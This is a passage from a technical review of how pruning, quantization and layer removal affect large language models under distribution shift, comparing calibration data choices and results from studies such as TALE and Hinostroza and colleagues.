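| RefinedWeb (filtered web text) | 54.0% | 56.3% | 52.2% |
| Wikipedia | 52.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Dense model, for comparison | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

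Pruning lowered performance by about ten points, much more than a poor choice of source did. The choice of source changed SparseGPT's results by 2.0 points on LLaMA-7B and 3.6 on Vicuna-7B, but Wanda's by only half a point on LLaMA-7B. SparseGPT may be more sensitive to the source because it adjusts the surviving weights, though the experiment doesn't test this. Larger models lost less. With SparseGPT and C4, performance fell by 10.4 points for LLaMA-7B and 5.4 for LLaMA-33B.

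The random choice of sample used for pruning can have a larger effect on a single task. When Williams and Aletras pruned LLaMA-7B with ten different samples from C4, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%. A difference of a few points between two pruned models on one shifted task is therefore weak evidence if each was pruned with only one sample.

Two papers on structured pruning, which removes whole groups of weights, test whether a model does better on the kind of text used to calibrate it. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) includes results for FLAP, an existing method, with half of LLaMA2-7B retained. *GRASPrune* (2026) has results for the same model at a ratio of 0.8, apparently the share retained. The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among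 ten equally likely tokens. PTB is a collection of newspaper text.

| Method and calibration text | WikiText-2 | PTB | C4 | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAP, WikiText-2 | 42.8 | 152.5 | – | 41.5% |
| FLAP, PTB | 63.9 | 119.6 | – | 40.6% |
| GRASPrune, WikiText-2 | 6.5 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 61.4% |
| GRASPrune, PTB | 7.7 | 14.9 | 11.8 | 58.6% |
| GRASPrune, C4 | 7.1 | 42.5 | 10.1 | 61.2% |

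Every test text had its lowest perplexity after calibration on text of the same kind. With FLAP, calibrating on the other text raised perplexity by 49% on WikiText-2 and 27% on PTB. With GRASPrune, perplexity on PTB more than tripled. But average task accuracy changed by only one to three points, so much of the advantage may come from matching the style and format of a text. These GRASPrune results vary only the text used to rescale the parts that survive pruning. Average accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 62.1% depending on the text used to choose those parts.

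Mixing texts doesn't reliably solve the problem. Another experiment in *GPrune-LLM* used a method called FANG to score importance on WikiText-2 alone or on WikiText-2 and PTB together. Three ways of combining the two texts lowered perplexity on PTB from 154.2 to as little as 114.2, but average task accuracy fell from 45.7% to between 42.0% and 42.8%.

*Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) reports that, in tests on nine tasks, calibrating on a task's own data did not necessarily give the best pruned model for that task. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), accuracy varied a lot with the calibration data for sentiment classification and one set of science questions, but little for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

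*Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) gives preliminary figures for a model made up of many specialised subnetworks. After calibration on mathematics problems, the pruned model scored 40.8% on a mathematics test and 58.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. After calibration on C4, it scored 38.9% and 61.7%. Each calibration set gave the higher score on the test closer to its content. Accuracy also declined slightly more slowly across languages with C4 than with mathematics problems.

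### Pruned and quantized models on out-of-distribution tasks

Hong and colleagues' study is the early reference point for how compressed language models perform under distribution shift. They halved the size of three 13-billion-weight models from 2023, either by 2:4 pruning or by quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 8. They also tested the dense 7-billion-weight version of each model. Each cell gives two changes in points relative to the dense 13B model, first on MMLU and then on the out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks of a trustworthiness benchmark.

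| Replacement | Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 7B model | −6.4, +8.4 | −9.8, −10.6 | −4.9, −2.6 |
| 8-bit quantization, AWQ | 0.0, 0.0 | +0.2, −0.5 | −0.1, +0.2 |
| 8-bit quantization, GPTQ | 0.0, +0.7 | +0.1, −0.5 | 0.0, +0.2 |
| Magnitude pruning | −19.2, −7.5 | −25.8, −28.7 | −21.8, −5.3 |
| SparseGPT | −13.3, −7.9 | −18.1, −17.3 | −15.2, −5.2 |
| Wanda | −17.9, −14.3 | −21.0, −27.6 | −19.0, −10.3 |

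Quantization changed almost nothing, while pruning lowered the OOD score by 5 to 29 points. The dense 7B model beat every pruned 13B model on both measures. This resembles Shen's result for filter pruning, where a small dense network was better than a large one pruned to the same size.

In seven of the nine pruned models, the OOD score fell by less than the MMLU score, so these figures don't show that pruning does extra harm under shift. The two scores come from different tasks, so the difference between their drops isn't a proper measure of excess drop. Still, a general loss of ability from removing half the weights without retraining could account for much of the fall in OOD scores.

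The MMLU score was also an unreliable guide to which pruning method to use. Wanda beat magnitude pruning on MMLU for all three models but lost about five to seven points more on the OOD tasks for the two chat models. Unlike magnitude pruning, Wanda uses calibration text to choose its mask, so the mask may have suited that text better than the test prompts. But SparseGPT also uses calibration text, and its OOD losses on the chat models were about the same as those of magnitude pruning.

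A model's OOD score can also drop because it stops following the required answer format. When Hong and colleagues quantized Llama 2 Chat to 3 bits with GPTQ, its OOD score fell by about 30 points, partly because the model answered "neg" or nothing at all when the instructions asked for "negative". A pruned model that made the same formatting errors would also lose points, even if it understood the unusual text. The cause of a drop is even harder to identify in *LLMCBench* (2024), because its robustness score combines OOD inputs with adversarial attacks.

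*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) also found that quantization did little harm to newer models. It lowered the trustworthiness scores of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with more than 1.5 billion weights by less than 2%. The effect of pruning depends on the pattern of zeros as well as their number. In *UniComp* (2026), nearly every score for Llama-3.1-8B was lower when Wanda used the 2:4 pattern than when it could remove any half of the weights. Hong's results for 2:4 pruning may therefore overstate the loss from 50% sparsity in general.

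### Removing whole layers

SparseGPT and Wanda thin out each layer but keep all of them. Layer removal takes out a few layers completely and leaves the others untouched. This is possible because each layer of a transformer adds an update $\Delta_\ell$ to the internal vector $h_\ell$ that it receives:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \Delta_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Removing the layer sets its update to zero, and the vector passes on unchanged.

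Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, report that removing layers can improve a model under distribution shift. They study TALE, a method that needs no retraining. TALE measures accuracy on validation data from the task of interest with each layer removed in turn, then deletes the layer whose removal raises accuracy most. It repeats this on the shortened model until no removal improves accuracy. Removing five layers from a 32-layer model takes 177 accuracy measurements, including the last round, which finds no layer to remove.

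In a controlled experiment with TALE, a 12-layer transformer learned to infer straight lines $f(x) = ax + b$ from examples in its input, with $a$ and $b$ drawn between −1 and 1. TALE found no layer worth removing for these lines. On out-of-distribution lines, with coefficients between −2 and 2, removing one layer cut the mean squared error by 15%, from 0.0405 to 0.0344. That is still more than 4,000 times the full model's error on the original lines, which was 0.000008. The 15% reduction was also measured on the validation data used to choose the layer.

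Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 120B on mathematics or code and treated other tests as out-of-distribution. This is a much looser definition, since the original models had probably seen similar material in pretraining. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Specialist and test | Full model | After TALE |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: MATH500 (in-distribution) | 87.5% | 87.5%, no layer removed |
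| Mathematics: MMLU | 36.7% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics: BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| Code: MMLU mathematics | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| Code: MMLU high-school computer science | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Code: MMLU college computer science | 53.0% | 61.0% |

Across both models, scores improved on all ten shifted tests, by 1 to 8 points and by 4.2 on average, but on none of the in-distribution tests. However, the in-distribution result for the 8B mathematics model is less informative than it looks, because the model's training data included the MATH500 problems, each repeated ten times. The paper also describes its tests inconsistently. For the 120B mathematics model, the text gives MMLU's mathematics questions as the in-distribution test, but the results table lists them as out-of-distribution, with a gain of seven points. If the text is right, that gain contradicts the paper's main claim.

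TALE needs labelled examples of the shifted task and produces a different model for each task. Its gains therefore show that a model can adapt to a known shift, not that it stays reliable under an unexpected one. Fine-tuning may also have caused some of the losses that TALE repaired. An unpruned LLaMA-3-8B, an earlier relative of the model that Sharma and colleagues specialised, scored 65.1% on MMLU in another study. If their 36.7% also refers to the full exam, as the text says, returning to the original model might have helped far more than removing layers.

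Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains to changes in the distances between the internal vectors of different tokens. These distances differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and removing the layers TALE selects narrows the difference. To test this explanation, they kept one of these layers but scaled down its update. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 36.7% with the full update to 38.9% with none. They describe the rise as having no reversals, but accuracy dipped from 37.4% to 37.0% along the way. The experiment supports the claim that this layer's update hurt accuracy on MMLU, but it doesn't establish that the distances were the reason.

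*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) also found that a layer can help with one kind of text and hurt with another. Removing block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on a mathematics dataset and lowered it by about 6% on a programming one. Many earlier studies judged a layer's importance by how much it changes the direction of its input. Hinostroza and colleagues show that this can mislead, because later layers may amplify a small change. They instead measure how much accuracy falls when each layer is removed, remove the least important layer, and measure the rest again.

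Hinostroza and colleagues call this pruning iterative, but unlike iterative pruning of image classifiers, it involves no retraining between steps. One-shot removal would choose all the layers from the first set of measurements. Repeating the measurements makes sense because removing one layer can make another more or less important. They also evaluated one-shot removal, but their main results use the iterative version. The next table shows average accuracy over eight tasks after they removed 25% of LLaMA3-8B.

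| How the layers were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 70.0% |
| By accuracy, separately for each task | 67.5% |
| By accuracy, on a mixture of all eight tasks | 65.0% |
| By accuracy, on one set of science questions | 63.2% |
| By change of direction, on the mixture | 60.1% |
| By accuracy, on C4 | 50.2% |

When layers were chosen by accuracy and one pruned model had to serve all the tasks, the choice of calibration data changed the result by up to 15 points. This was far more than in Williams and Aletras's experiments, which pruned individual weights. Choosing layers by change of direction gave about 60% accuracy whatever the calibration data. Accuracy is thus the better criterion when the future tasks are known, but risky otherwise. LLaMA3-8B gained two points on BoolQ when its layers were chosen for each task, but it lost accuracy on average, unlike the models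 TALE pruned for single tasks. TALE stops when removing layers no longer helps, whereas Hinostroza and colleagues continued until they had removed a quarter of the model.

A short fine-tuning stage reduced these differences. A model that had lost a random quarter of its layers then did about as well as models whose removed layers had been chosen carefully. The choice still mattered when half the layers were removed. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, choosing layers by accuracy gave 42.2, by change of direction 31.2, and at random 20.5. Hinostroza and colleagues used the test data to decide when to stop fine-tuning, which probably inflated all of these scores.

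### Missing comparisons

Liu found that some large image classifiers trained from scratch with a fixed random mask were as reliable as dense ones. The main experiments by Hong, Williams, Sharma and Hinostroza can't show whether this holds for large language models, because they all start from a fully trained model. They also can't show whether a mask that changes during training would help. Wu's vision transformer, trained with such a mask, gained less than half a point on corrupted images, but that is a different kind of model and task.

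These studies also don't test on shifted text how one-shot pruning of individual weights compares with repeated rounds of pruning and retraining. Janusz's benchmark included a small language model, but tested it only on unshifted data. Hinostroza's random removal of layers is the closest of these experiments to a random mask, but the remaining layers keep their weights from dense training.
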